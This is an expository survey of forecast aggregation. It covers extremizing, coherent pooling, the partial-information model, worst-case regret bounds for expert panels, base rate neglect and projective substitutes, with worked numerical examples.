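Suppose two experts both report 70%, which is odds of 7/3. Their combined odds are the product of their individual odds, 49/9, divided by the prior odds. With a prior of 30%, the prior odds are 3/7 and the combined odds are about 12.7, or a probability of 93%.

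| Prior | Conditionally independent signals | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 70% |
| 50% | 84% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 38% | 70% |

The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median all give 70% in every row. With a 70% prior, 70% is correct because neither expert has learned anything that changes the forecast. With a 90% prior, each expert has found evidence against the event, and together the two pieces make it less likely than not, so pushing 70% towards 100% would be a serious mistake. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) therefore recommends moving away from the prior mean, not simply towards the nearest end of the scale.

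### Which pools can be right

In *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) started with a formula for combining forecasts and asked whether any information structure would make it the correct one. If so, they call the formula *coherent*. Their experts share the aggregator's prior and know more than the aggregator does, so the aggregator would adopt any expert's forecast if it were the only one available.

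They allow a linear pool to include the prior p₀ as a third ingredient:

p = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₀p₀, with a₁ + a₂ + a₀ = 1

If a coherent formula combines two experts' forecasts and the prior in a weighted sum, the three weights provably cannot all be positive. With no weight on the prior, the formula is the ordinary linear pool, which is coherent only if one expert makes the other redundant or the two always agree. In the typical coherent case, the prior has a negative weight, which pushes the result away from the prior. One coherent formula is p₁ + p₂ − p₀, where p₁ and p₂ are the forecasts and p₀ is the prior. It subtracts the prior once because both forecasts already include it.

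The push away from the prior can be small, as one of their models shows. Suppose two doctors want to forecast whether a new drug will help the next patient, and at first every recovery rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. Each has treated 10 patients, with none in common, and seen 8 recover, so each forecasts (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 75%. A doctor with both sets of records would forecast (16 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 77%. That forecast is a linear pool with weights of 12/22 on each doctor's forecast and −2/22 on the 50% prior.

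Bordley's formula, which would give 90%, doesn't apply because both doctors' records depend on the drug's recovery rate and so are not conditionally independent given the next patient's outcome. If each doctor had treated thousands of patients and seen 75% recover, the combined forecast would stay at about 75%, since the remaining uncertainty would be chance. So an aggregator who knows that experts collected their data separately cannot conclude that extremizing will help much.

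Dawid and colleagues analyze the logarithmic pool with a model in which each expert sees a normally distributed measurement whose mean depends on the outcome. If two experts' measurements are equally informative and have correlation r given the outcome, the correct combined forecast is 2/(1 + r) times as far from the prior, in log-odds, as the equally weighted logarithmic pool. This is Bordley's formula when r = 0, and it approaches the logarithmic pool as r approaches 1. If both experts forecast 70% and r = 0.5, the correct combined forecast is 76% for a prior of 50% and 80% for a prior of 30%.

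One expert's weight can also be negative. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the second measurement separates the two outcomes twice as strongly as the first. The weights are about −1.67 on the first expert's log-odds, 1.67 on the second's and 1 on the prior's. If the weaker expert becomes more optimistic while the stronger one doesn't change, the combined probability should fall, because the weaker measurement mostly shows how much of the stronger one is shared error. Dawid and colleagues conjectured that in a broad family of formulas, including the logarithmic pool, the weights on the experts and the prior can never all be positive, but they proved this only for the linear pool.

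### How overlap determines the right amount

The correct amount of extremizing can remain uncertain even when the aggregator knows how often every combination of forecasts occurs. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. One expert learns whether the situation is in the pair A and B, and the other learns whether it is in the pair A and C. Here are two versions with figures filled in:

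| Chance of the event in | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Second version | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

In both versions each expert reports 70% or 30%, and each of the four possible pairs of forecasts occurs a quarter of the time. If both report 70%, the situation must be A, but the correct probability is 80% in the first version and 100% in the second. Dawid and colleagues describe a more extreme result. Whenever the joint distribution of two experts' forecasts is coherent and has a density, it is consistent with the two forecasts together determining whether the event happens.

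An aggregator therefore has to assume something about how the evidence overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar propose a *partial-information model*, in which a pool of information of total size 1 consists of many tiny pieces, some favouring the event and some opposing it. The event happens if the total is positive, which makes the prior 50%. Each expert sees the sum of the pieces in some part of the pool. If that part has size d and its sum is s, the unseen remainder is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 − d, so the expert reports

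p = Φ(s/√(1 − d))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An expert who sees nothing always reports 50%, and one who sees the whole pool always reports 0% or 100%.

The simplest version gives all n experts parts of equal size d and lets any two of them share a fraction v of what they see. To find the best combined forecast, the aggregator converts each probability with the inverse of Φ, a scale that behaves much like log-odds, and takes the average. The aggregator then multiplies the average by

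g × √((1 − d)/(1 − gd)), where g = n/(1 + (n − 1)v)

and converts the result back to a probability. If every expert sees a tenth of the pool and reports 70%, the answers are:

| Overlap between any two experts | Two experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 76% | 82% |
| 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Complete | 70% | 70% |

(The 87% is higher than the 84% from Bordley's formula because the signals in this model are independent overall, not independent once the outcome is fixed.)

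The multiplier grows with the number of experts and with how much each one knows, and it shrinks as their evidence overlaps more. Satopää and colleagues conclude that an average suits people who work closely together, while people who study different sources need something more like a vote, in which the evidence adds up. They also compared the averaged forecast with that of someone who has seen all the experts' evidence. In their model, unless all the forecasts are the same, moving the average slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt, though it can still hurt on any particular question.

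The model can estimate d and v from the forecasts on a single question, without past outcomes. Forecasts far from 50% suggest that the experts know a lot, and forecasts close together suggest that they know the same things. In the 2014 preprint of the paper, Satopää and colleagues tried this on 123 questions about world politics, using early forecasts from 44 people whom a forecasting tournament had selected for accuracy. The model had a mean Brier score of 0.123, against 0.128 for the logarithmic pool and 0.132 for the linear pool. The gain is modest. The model also assumes a prior of 50%, but only about 19% of the events happened, so pushing low forecasts towards zero may help partly because of the low base rate. An aggregator can also fit the amount of extremizing to past outcomes, as researchers did in the tournaments, or choose the amount with the best worst-case guarantee.

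### Two reasons to extremize

The first reason given in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) does not depend on private evidence. Because probabilities stop at 0 and 1, random errors near the ends of the scale tend to pull the average towards 50%. Suppose the available evidence justifies 95%. One expert correctly reports 95%, and two others err by 2 in log-odds in opposite directions, reporting 99.3% and 72%. The average is about 89%. The median and the average in log-odds are both still 95%, so this reason applies mainly to the linear pool.

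Baron and colleagues' other reason is the one behind the partial-information model. Each forecaster sensibly allows for her own ignorance, but the group knows more than any member. This affects the median and the average log-odds as well as the mean. They point out that comparing the mean with the median can therefore help separate the two effects, and they found that the same kind of curve can approximately correct both effects, with different settings for the mean and the median.

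### When extremizing makes a forecast worse

Extremizing can fail even for calibrated experts with conditionally independent signals. Suppose the prior is 30% and the experts report 60% and 10%. Their average is 35%, so extremizing, which moves the average away from the prior, would raise it. But Bordley's formula gives 28%, because the evidence against the event is slightly stronger than the evidence for it. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) studied when an aggregator should make the average less extreme. They found that the best rule for a given model of the experts' information does not always extremize.

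Baron and colleagues' second reason does not apply when forecasters share the same evidence. If ten analysts have read the same report and all say 70%, the combined forecast should still be 70%. Treating their evidence as conditionally independent would give a figure above 99.9%.

The proofs that an average is underconfident assume calibrated experts, and enough overconfidence can reverse the conclusion. Suppose two experts report 90% whenever their evidence justifies only 70%, and the prior is 50%. If their signals are conditionally independent, the right answer is 84%, so even the plain average of 90% is too high. Bordley's formula, applied to the reported figures, gives almost 99%. If the experts have the same evidence, the right answer is only 70%.

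Forecasts that contain random error may need correcting in either direction. In the example with three experts, an aggregator who has only the forecast of 99.3% should lower it towards 95%, whereas one who averages all three should raise the result from 89%. Satopää considers a very large crowd in which each forecast is a calibrated one plus random error. Averaging removes the error but leaves an average of calibrated forecasts, which still wastes information. By contrast, a rule built on the partial-information model treats every difference between forecasts as a difference in evidence, so it also fits the errors.

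How much the wasted information matters depends on how much of the disagreement in real forecasts is error. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses a statistical model to separate bias, information and noise in people's probability estimates. They found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while more elaborate methods, such as prediction markets, also reduce bias and use more of the forecasters' information.

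## Worst-case limits when only the forecasts are seen

Every correction for wasted information needs something that the forecasts do not contain, such as the prior, the overlap between the experts' evidence, or a record of past outcomes. Arieli and colleagues asked what an aggregator can guarantee without any of these.

### A game against an adversary

Arieli and colleagues treat the problem as a game. The aggregator chooses a combination rule, and an adversary chooses an information structure from a class that the aggregator knows. The outcome and the signals are drawn at random from that structure, and the experts report their correct forecasts. The aggregator's loss is the rule's Brier score minus the omniscient forecaster's. The rule's worst-case regret is the largest expected loss the adversary can inflict. Imagining an adversary gives a guarantee that covers every structure in the class,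 so nobody has to judge which structures are likely.

If all the signals together give the event a probability of q, the unavoidable part of the expected Brier score, q(1 − q), is the same for the rule and the omniscient forecaster. It cancels, which leaves the expected squared distance between their forecasts:

expected loss = E[(f(x₁, …, xₙ) − q)²]

where f is the rule and x₁ to xₙ are the experts' forecasts. A regret of 0.0225 therefore means that the rule's root-mean-square distance from the omniscient forecast is 15 percentage points in the worst case. A regret of 0.25 means 50 points.

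To prove that every rule must lose at least a certain amount, theorists let the adversary pick at random between structures that can produce the same forecasts but have different correct answers. A rule returns the same number for the same forecasts, so it must be wrong in at least one structure. Its loss in the worst structure is at least its average loss across them.

### Two useless clues that settle the question

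The aggregator can guarantee nothing worthwhile if the adversary may choose any information structure. Suppose, for example, that someone tosses two fair coins, and the event happens if they land differently. Each of two experts sees a different coin. Seeing one coin gives no information about whether the two differ, so both experts always correctly report 50%. But anyone who sees both coins knows the outcome.

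Every rule receives the same two forecasts of 50% each time. Its best response is 50%, which has a Brier score of 1/4, while the omniscient forecaster scores 0. Every rule therefore has a regret of at least 1/4. An aggregator who ignores the experts and always forecasts 50% has a regret of at most 1/4, so no rule has a better guarantee.

Regret can also approach 1/4 against a benchmark limited to the forecasts. This matters because the experts' reports in the original example contain no information for any aggregator to find, which arguably makes the omniscient benchmark unfair. Arieli and colleagues slightly alter the example to create two versions, in which each expert reports about 47% or 52%. In one version, the event happens exactly when the reports match, and in the other, exactly when they differ. Someone who knows which version applies can infer the outcome from the forecasts, but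 someone who does not can do hardly better than 50%. The regret approaches 1/4 as the reports move closer to 50%.

A useful guarantee therefore requires ruling out evidence that is worthless in separate pieces but decisive when combined. Arieli and colleagues examine two classes of evidence without this property.

### When one expert knows everything the other knows

Two experts are Blackwell-ordered if one sees everything the other sees, and possibly more. The correct combined forecast is then the better-informed expert's forecast, and the aggregator's only difficulty is not knowing which expert that is.

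The simple average does badly when the experts' knowledge is very unequal. Suppose the prior is 50%, one expert knows nothing more, and the other knows the outcome. The forecasts are 50% and either 0% or 100%, so the average is always 25 percentage points from the truth. Its regret is 0.25² = 0.0625, and no other Blackwell-ordered structure gives it a larger regret.

Following the more extreme forecast has an even weaker guarantee. Suppose the less-informed expert reports 20% or 80%, equally often. After a report of 20%, the better-informed expert reports 0% five times in seven and 70% twice in seven, and the pattern after 80% is the mirror image. When the forecasts are 20% and 70%, the rule picks 20%, although 70% is correct. The rule is off by 50 points in 2/7 of all cases, so its regret is at least 0.071.

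The best possible guarantee comes from a structure of the same kind. The less-informed expert reports x or 1 − x with equal probability, where x is below 1/2. After a report of x, the better-informed expert reports 0 or 1 − x. Calibration requires these forecasts to average x, so the probability of 1 − x must be x/(1 − x). After a report of 1 − x, the better-informed expert reports 1 or x, with a probability of x/(1 − x) for x. The adversary tosses a coin to decide which expert is better informed.

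When the aggregator sees one forecast of x and one of 1 − x, each is equally likely to be correct. The best response is 1/2, which misses the correct forecast by 1/2 − x. This happens with probability x/(1 − x), so every rule has a regret of at least

x/(1 − x) × (1/2 − x)²

The adversary chooses x to make this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4x² − 6x + 1 = 0, whose solution below 1/2 is x = (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.19. The regret is then (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225. About 24% of the time in this worst case, one forecast is 19% and the other is 81%, and the aggregator's 50% is 31 points off.

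A weighted average of the two forecasts reaches this bound. Arieli and colleagues weight a forecast of x in proportion to its *precision*, 1/(x(1 − x)), which is high near 0 and 1. If the forecasts are more than 40 points apart, they use the square root of the precision instead, which gives the more extreme forecast a smaller share of the weight. Forecasts of 10% and 40% combine to about 18%, while their simple average is 25%. Forecasts of 10% and 70% combine to about 34%.

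The lower bound has a full proof, but the proof that the precision-weighted rule attains it relies on a computer search. Any Blackwell-ordered structure is a mixture of simple ones in which the less-informed expert always gives the same forecast and the better-informed expert gives one of two forecasts. The rule's expected loss on the mixture is the weighted average of its losses on the simple structures, so its largest loss occurs on a simple structure. Each simple structure has three parameters, and Arieli and colleagues used Matlab to search for the values that maximize the loss.

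### Two experts with independent evidence

When two experts have conditionally independent signals, the prior is all the aggregator lacks to compute the exact answer with Bordley's formula. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prior chance of rain is 30% and each forecaster reports either 10% or 50%. If both report 50%, each has found evidence for rain, and the correct combined forecast is 70%.

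Two reports of 50% are ambiguous when the prior is unknown. Suppose the prior is x, below 1/2, and each expert reports either 0% or 50%. Two reports of 50% then mean that both experts found evidence for the event, and the correct forecast is 1 − x. If instead the prior is 1 − x and each expert reports either 100% or 50%, two reports of 50% mean that both found evidence against the event, and the correct forecast is x. The aggregator cannot tell these situations apart and can do no better than to forecast 1/2. Two reports of 50% occur with probability x/(1 − x) under either prior, so the regret is again at least x/(1 − x) × (1/2 − x)². The maximum of this bound is the same 0.0225.

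Arieli and colleagues propose the *average-prior rule*, which uses the average of the two forecasts in Bordley's formula as a guess at the true prior. For forecasts of 10% and 70%, the average is 40% and the formula gives 28%. If the experts agree, the rule returns their shared forecast.

This rule has a worst-case regret of 0.0260, which occurs when the prior is 12%, one expert has no information and always reports 12%, and the other reports either 0% or 74.6%. When the forecasts are 12% and 74.6%, the correct combined forecast is 74.6%. But the rule uses 43% as the prior, so it treats the 12% as evidence against the event and returns 34%. A small adjustment to the guessed prior lowers the worst-case regret to 0.0250. Arieli and colleagues conjectured that if the two experts' signals also have the same distribution, the original average-prior rule attains 0.0225. Their numerical work supported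 this, but they could not prove it.

Guo and colleagues found a better rule by having a computer play the game repeatedly. The adversary starts with equal weights on a long list of information structures. In each round, the aggregator finds the best rule for the current weights, and the adversary then shifts weight towards the structures where that rule has the highest regret. The average of the aggregator's rules over many rounds has an estimated regret of 0.0226, nearly equal to the lower bound. This averaged rule is a table of computed values with no formula. When both forecasts are near 10%, its combined forecast is closer to 0% than those of the average-prior rules, and when both are near 90%, it is closer to 100%.

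The computed rule can respond very sharply to small changes in the forecasts, such as those caused by experts rounding their numbers. Guo and colleagues therefore also limited how fast the output may change. Allowing it to move at most about 4 points for each point of change in a forecast raised the regret only to around 0.024.

Chen and colleagues then found a simple formula that does equally well. It adds the experts' log-odds after multiplying each by a constant α:

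ln(p*/(1 − p*)) = α ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + α ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))

With α = 0.5168, the worst-case regret is 0.022599, which is within 0.00006 of the lower bound. This figure comes from a numerical search followed by a finer check around the worst cases.

The formula with α = 0.5 is the equally weighted logarithmic pool, so the near-optimal rule is that pool extremized by about 3%. It turns two forecasts of 70% into 70.6%. The correct answer can be much higher or much lower, depending on the prior, so a rule that must allow for every prior cannot move far from 70% in either direction, even though the experts' evidence is independent.

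### Evidence about conditions

In the results so far, the evidence could be about the outcome itself, so enough of it could justify a forecast near 0% or 100%. Evidence about conditions that affect the outcome cannot justify such extreme forecasts. If rain has an 80% chance when air pressure is low and a 10% chance when it is high, no amount of evidence about the pressure can justify a forecast above 80%. Chen and colleagues study two experts with independent evidence about which of two conditions holds, and an aggregator who knows neither how likely each condition is nor how likely the event is under each.

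When an aggregator sees only the forecasts, every combination rule has a proven regret of at least 31/1326, or about 0.0234. In the example used for the proof, each expert reports either 1/6 or 5/6 as the chance of rain, and the two conditions are equally likely. If the chance of rain is 0 under one condition and 5/6 under the other, an expert can report 5/6 only when the rainier condition holds. The correct forecast is therefore 5/6 when the experts disagree. If the chances are instead 1/6 and 1, an expert can report 1/6 only when the less rainy condition holds, so the correct forecast when they disagree is 1/6. An aggregator who sees the experts disagree cannot know which case applies.

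The log-odds rule with α = 0.585 has a regret of 0.0255 in this setting, so the best possible guarantee lies between 0.0234 and 0.0255. The table compares the rules for two experts with conditionally independent signals.

| Rule | Regret, evidence about the outcome | Regret, evidence about conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Average-prior rule | 0.0260 | 0.0311 |
| Adjusted average-prior rule | 0.0250 | 0.0303 |
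| Computed rule of Guo and colleagues | 0.0226 | not reported |
| Log-odds rule, best α for each column | 0.0226 | 0.0255 |
| Proved lower bound for every rule | 0.0225 | 0.0234 |

The figures for particular rules come from numerical searches, and only the last row has a complete proof. When the evidence concerns conditions, the average-prior rules lose more of their advantage than the log-odds rule does. This change makes no difference for Blackwell-ordered experts, because the correct forecast is still the better-informed expert's. The precision-weighted rule's regret therefore stays at 0.0225.

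### Why more experts can mean more regret

One would expect a larger panel to help. Arieli and colleagues proved that it can instead push the worst-case regret towards its maximum. If n experts have conditionally independent signals with the same distribution, every rule has a regret of at least

1/4 − 3√(ln n/n)

This approaches 1/4 as n grows, so an aggregator with an enormous panel can guarantee almost nothing beyond what always answering 50% would achieve.

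The proof starts from an example in which every expert reports either 25% or 75%, and the prior is either 50% or 70%.

| Prior | Share of experts reporting 75% if the event happens | Share reporting 75% if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 70% | 96% | 75% |

Suppose three-quarters of a large panel report 75%. If the prior is 50%, the event is almost certain to happen. But if the prior is 70%, it is almost certain not to happen, because otherwise nearly everyone would have reported 75%. So an aggregator who knows the prior can be almost sure of the outcome, but one who doesn't may be unable to tell which outcome is more likely.

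If the adversary uses the 50% prior with probability 3/8 and the 70% prior with probability 5/8, this ambiguous pattern appears 3/8 of the time, and the event happens in exactly half of those cases. With a very large panel, the aggregator's expected loss is at least 3/8 × 1/4, or about 0.094. Fifty experts are enough to force a regret above 0.08, because someone who knows the prior can nearly always infer the outcome from fifty reports.

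To bring the regret up to 1/4, Arieli and colleagues build a chain of k priors. The panel's reports when the event happens under one prior look the same as when it does not happen under the next. Only the two ends of the chain reveal the outcome. The experts' forecasts must also be close to 50%, at 1/2 ± 1/(4k), because otherwise the adversary would have to put too much probability on one end. With ten priors, the experts report 47.5% or 52.5%, all ten priors lie between 50% and 52%, and the aggregator's expected Brier score is at least 0.216.

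Such a small doubt about the prior matters so much because Bordley's formula subtracts the prior log-odds n − 1 times when it combines n forecasts. With 1,001 experts, an error of 0.01 in the prior log-odds shifts the combined log-odds by 10, which is enough to turn near-certainty that the event will happen into near-certainty that it won't.

Regret grows with the panel because the omniscient benchmark, which can combine thousands of weak clues, gets better, not because the aggregator's forecasts get worse. With only two experts from the chain example, the clues would be worth little even to the omniscient forecaster, so the regret would be small.

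The formula's lower bound is also weak for panels of ordinary size. It is practically zero for 1,000 experts and about 0.16 for 10,000. For a panel of fifty, the example with two priors is much more informative.

### What a little more knowledge is worth

These limits arise because the aggregator doesn't know the prior, so an aggregator who learns it can avoid them. Chen and colleagues consider an aggregator who knows how often each expert gives each forecast, which a long record of forecasts would show even without the outcomes. A calibrated expert's forecasts average to the prior, so the aggregator can recover it. If the experts have conditionally independent evidence about the outcome itself, the aggregator can then apply Bordley's formula and have no regret. If the experts are Blackwell-ordered, the better-informed expert's forecasts are more spread out, so the aggregator can identify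 and follow that expert.

This knowledge helps less in other cases. In the example with two coins, the record contains only forecasts of 50% from both experts, so the regret stays at 1/4. If the evidence concerns unknown conditions, the regret is still at least 0.0225. A version of the log-odds rule that also subtracts part of the prior log-odds comes close to this limit, with a regret of 0.0228.

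*Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* considers an aggregator with a different kind of knowledge. The aggregator knows the type of each case and what each expert forecasts for each type, but not how likely the event is for each type. For example, patients may be of three equally common types, A, B and C. One doctor reports 30% for types A and B and 70% for type C. Another reports 10% for type A and 60% for types B and C. Because the doctors are calibrated, the average risk across types A and B must be 30%. Type A has a risk of 10%, so type B must have a risk of 50%. The aggregator can now give the right forecast for every type, which neither doctor could.

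With more types and experts, the reports may not determine every risk. The aggregator can still look for a forecast that is calibrated and more informative than a chosen expert's. If the forecast for a given type may be partly random, an efficient algorithm finds such a forecast whenever one exists. If the forecast for each type must be fixed, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. This is true even with only two experts, one of whom always reports the overall average.

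### Experts who neglect the prior

All of these guarantees assume that the experts apply Bayes' rule correctly. Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, studied two experts with conditionally independent signals who give the prior too little weight, a common mistake known as base rate neglect. In their model, an expert's log-odds are

λ × (prior log-odds) + (strength of the expert's evidence)

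where λ is 1 for a correct forecaster and 0 for one who ignores the prior completely.

Suppose a disease affects 15% of people, and two doctors run separate tests that are each 80% accurate. If both tests are positive, the correct probability of disease is 74%. An aggregator who doesn't know the 15% base rate might multiply the doctors' odds.

| Weight on the prior (λ) | Each doctor's forecast | Result of multiplying the odds |
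|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 74% |
| 0 | 80% | 94% |

If two doctors each give the prior half its proper weight, both of their forecasts are wrong, but multiplying their odds gives the right answer because the prior is then counted once. The regret is therefore zero for any prior and any conditionally independent evidence, whereas no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0225 with two perfect forecasters. But if both doctors ignore the prior entirely, the regret can approach 1/4, because a doctor with no evidence then reports 50% even for an almost impossible event.

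The aggregator will rarely know λ. Kong and colleagues adapted the average-prior rule by assuming that λ is 0.7. For any true λ between 0 and 1, the adapted rule's regret is within about 0.013 of the lowest possible for that λ. The corresponding figure is 0.062 for the simple average and at least 0.051 for the original average-prior rule.

They then tested the rules on forecasts from 291 people. Each participant learned how many red and blue balls were in each of two boxes, how likely each box was to be chosen, and the colour of one ball drawn from the chosen box. The participant then estimated the probability that the ball came from the left box. Only 12% of the answers agreed with Bayes' rule, and 57% lay outside the range the model allows. About 19% just repeated the prior, which is the opposite mistake to neglecting it.

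Kong and colleagues paired these answers to form almost 30,000 two-expert problems. The simple average did best, with a mean squared distance of 0.0627 from the correct forecast, followed by the average-prior rule with 0.0638. The rule that assumes λ = 0.7 scored 0.0702. If the participants had all used Bayes' rule, the simple average would have scored 0.0091 and the average-prior rule 0.0076. The participants' errors affected accuracy far more than the choice of rule did, and they reversed the order of the two best-known rules. When every answer in a problem fit the model, a rule that assumes λ = 0.5 scored 0.0063, slightly better than any tested rule did with perfect forecasts.

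### Experts who lie

Some experts may mislead the aggregator on purpose. Guo and Kong studied this in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) for experts who report decisions instead of probabilities. When the aggregator's loss is absolute error, the best rule is a truncated mean, which drops some of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. With more varied information structures and reports, they found that even the optimal rule is vulnerable to adversarial experts. They left probability forecasts to later work because a dishonest expert who can report any number between 0 and 1 has more ways to mislead.

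A dishonest expert can easily manipulate the rules with the lowest regret. A calibrated expert reports 0% only when the event cannot happen, so the precision-weighted, average-prior and log-odds rules all return 0% when one expert reports 0% and the other reports anything below 100%. If an honest expert reports 90% and a dishonest one reports 0%, all three rules return 0%. The simple average, which has the highest regret of the four with honest experts, returns 45%.

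## Many experts with overlapping information

Most of the guarantees so far cover only two experts, and the results for large panels are discouraging. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden look for guarantees that hold for any number of experts, whose evidence may overlap in many ways. The experts can forecast any numerical quantity, and each reports its expected value given her signal. The aggregator tries to combine these reports into a forecast with a small expected squared error. A yes-or-no event is the special case in which the quantity is 0 or 1, and the squared error is then the Brier score.

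In one example, the American economy has grown by 3% a year on average, and three machine learning models forecast growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1% for next year. The average forecast is 1.3%. A better forecast may be closer to the historical 3% or further from it, depending on how much the models' evidence overlaps.

### The share of the possible improvement

Let Y be the quantity and X the combined forecast. The rule's improvement over the prior is

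v(X) = E[(Y − prior)²] − E[(Y − X)²]

The approximation ratio divides the rule's improvement over the prior by the omniscient forecaster's improvement. The ratio is negative if the rule does worse than the prior. Unlike regret, it doesn't depend on the units, so it is the same whether the experts forecast in dollars or cents.

As with regret, the unavoidable error cancels out, which leaves

ratio = 1 − E[(Y* − X)²] / E[(Y* − prior)²]

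where Y* is the omniscient forecast. A rule that always moves half of the way from the prior to the omniscient forecast therefore has a ratio of 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75.

### What a random expert guarantees

The example with two coins, each useless alone, shows that no rule can guarantee a positive ratio for every information structure. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that the signals are informational substitutes, which means that an expert's signal adds less when the aggregator already knows more of the others. They start from a definition by Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner called *weak substitutes*. Let v(A) be the improvement over the prior from knowing every signal in a group A. The condition is that

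v(A and i) − v(A) ≥ v(B and i) − v(B)

for every expert i and every group A that is part of a larger group B. The two coins violate it, because the second coin is worth nothing alone but 1/4 to someone who has seen the first.

Under weak substitutes, an aggregator who copies a randomly chosen expert captures at least 1/k of the possible improvement, where k is the number of experts. To see why, imagine learning the signals one at a time. Each signal adds at most what it would have added alone, so

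v(1) + v(2) + … + v(k) ≥ v(everyone)

The random expert's expected improvement is the left side divided by k, which is at least v(everyone)/k.

No rule can beat this guarantee. The proof uses a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 for splitting a secret among several people. Suppose the secret is the quantity being forecast, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A random straight line crosses the vertical axis at the secret, and each expert learns the height of the line at a different point. Any two experts can work out the line, and so the secret, but one expert alone learns nothing about it. (For this to be exactly true, the arithmetic has to wrap around at a prime number, as hours wrap around at 12.) Replacing the line with a random curve of degree r − 1 means that it takes r experts together to recover the secret. If r is 1, the curve is flat and every expert sees the secret.

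Neyman and Roughgarden choose *r* at random from 1 to *k* and announce it to the experts. A group of *a* experts can recover the secret if *r* is at most *a*, which has probability *a*/*k*, so the group's signals are worth *a*/*k*. Each new expert adds exactly 1/*k*, whoever is already in the group, so weak substitutes holds. But every expert reports 0 unless *r* is 1. The forecasts therefore reveal the secret with probability only 1/*k*, and no rule can have a ratio above 1/*k*, even if the aggregator knows the prior.

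For any r above 1, the signals are complements, as with the two coins. The weak substitutes condition does not capture this because it depends only on the average value of the signals over all values of r.

### A condition that rules out split secrets

Neyman and Roughgarden introduce a stronger condition, *projective substitutes*, which concerns how well one group can predict another group's forecast. Let Y_B be the forecast of a group B that has pooled its signals, and let Y_B→A be group A's best prediction of that forecast. The condition is that telling both groups the signal of any expert i never makes this prediction less accurate:

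E[(Y_B − Y_B→A)²] ≥ E[(Y_B,i − Y_B,i→A,i)²]

This must hold for any two groups. Weak substitutes requires it only when A is part of B.

The split secret fails the test even with two experts. Expert 1 can always predict expert 2's forecast exactly, because if r is 1 they both know the secret, and if r is 2 they both report 0. After expert 1 reveals her point on the line, she can no longer predict his forecast when r is 2, because he can work out the secret but she still can't.

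Many ordinary cases meet the condition. A numerical example from the paper can be told as a story about two analysts who forecast how many of two shops had a rise in sales. Each analyst learns whether sales rose or fell at a different shop. A rise and a fall are equally likely at each shop, and sales at the two shops move the same way 60% of the time. An analyst who sees a rise forecasts 1.6, and one who sees a fall forecasts 0.4. The second analyst's best prediction of the first analyst's forecast is 1.12 if she saw a rise and 0.88 if she saw a fall, with an expected squared error of about 0.35. If she tells him what she saw, his forecast becomes exactly right, and her expected squared error in predicting it falls to 0.24.

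The projective substitutes condition can also be interpreted in terms of incentives. Suppose experts never lie but may withhold evidence. An organizer collects the evidence they reveal, announces who revealed it, sorts the experts into teams and pays each team for predicting the organizer's own forecast. The condition holds exactly when revealing evidence is every expert's best choice, regardless of how the teams are formed and what the other experts do.

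Neyman later showed that the condition covers all *additive evidence*, in which the quantity is a sum of independent pieces and each piece is visible to some group of experts. For such evidence, the only pieces group A fails to predict are those that someone in group B sees and nobody in A sees. Adding the same expert to both groups can remove pieces from this set but can't add any.

### Averaging without the prior

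Under projective substitutes, the simple average does better than a random expert. A simplified version of Neyman and Roughgarden's proof for two experts shows why. Let V be the omniscient forecaster's improvement over the prior, let G₁ and G₂ be the expected squared distances from the two experts' forecasts to the omniscient one, and let D be the expected squared difference between the two forecasts. Averaging again beats a random expert by D/4, so the average's expected squared distance from the omniscient forecast is

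(G₁ + G₂)/2 − D/4

Projective substitutes guarantees some disagreement whenever the experts have much to learn from each other. Under this condition, expert 1's error in predicting expert 2's forecast is at least G₁, the amount she would still gain from his signal. Her own forecast is one possible prediction of his, so D is at least G₁. By the same argument, D is at least G₂, so it is at least the average of G₁ and G₂. The average forecast's loss is therefore at most 3/8 of G₁ + G₂. Weak substitutes implies that G₁ + G₂ is at most V, so the average forecast captures at least 5/8 of the possible improvement, compared with at least 1/2 for a random expert.

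Either the forecasts differ, in which case averaging them helps, or they are already fairly accurate. A sharper version of this argument raises the guarantee from 5/8 to 0.706. For k experts, the guarantee approaches (1 + √3/2)/k, or about 1.866/k, as k grows.

Without the prior, no rule can guarantee a ratio above 2/k − 1/k². The example used in the proof can be pictured as a company with k sales regions, where sales in each region vary independently around the same typical figure. Each region's manager forecasts the company's total sales, knowing only the typical figure and the actual sales in her own region. Suppose there are five regions, the typical figure is 100, and actual sales are 110, 100, 95, 105 and 115. The managers forecast 510, 500, 495, 505 and 515, which average 505, but the true total is 525.

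An aggregator who knew the prior of 500 could add up the managers' differences from it, 10 + 0 − 5 + 5 + 15 = 25, and get exactly 525. In general,

total = (sum of the forecasts) − (k − 1) × prior

An aggregator who doesn't know the prior has to estimate it from the forecasts, which are scattered around it. The natural estimate is their average, 505. Putting that into the formula gives 2,525 − 4 × 505 = 505, so the combined forecast is again the simple average.

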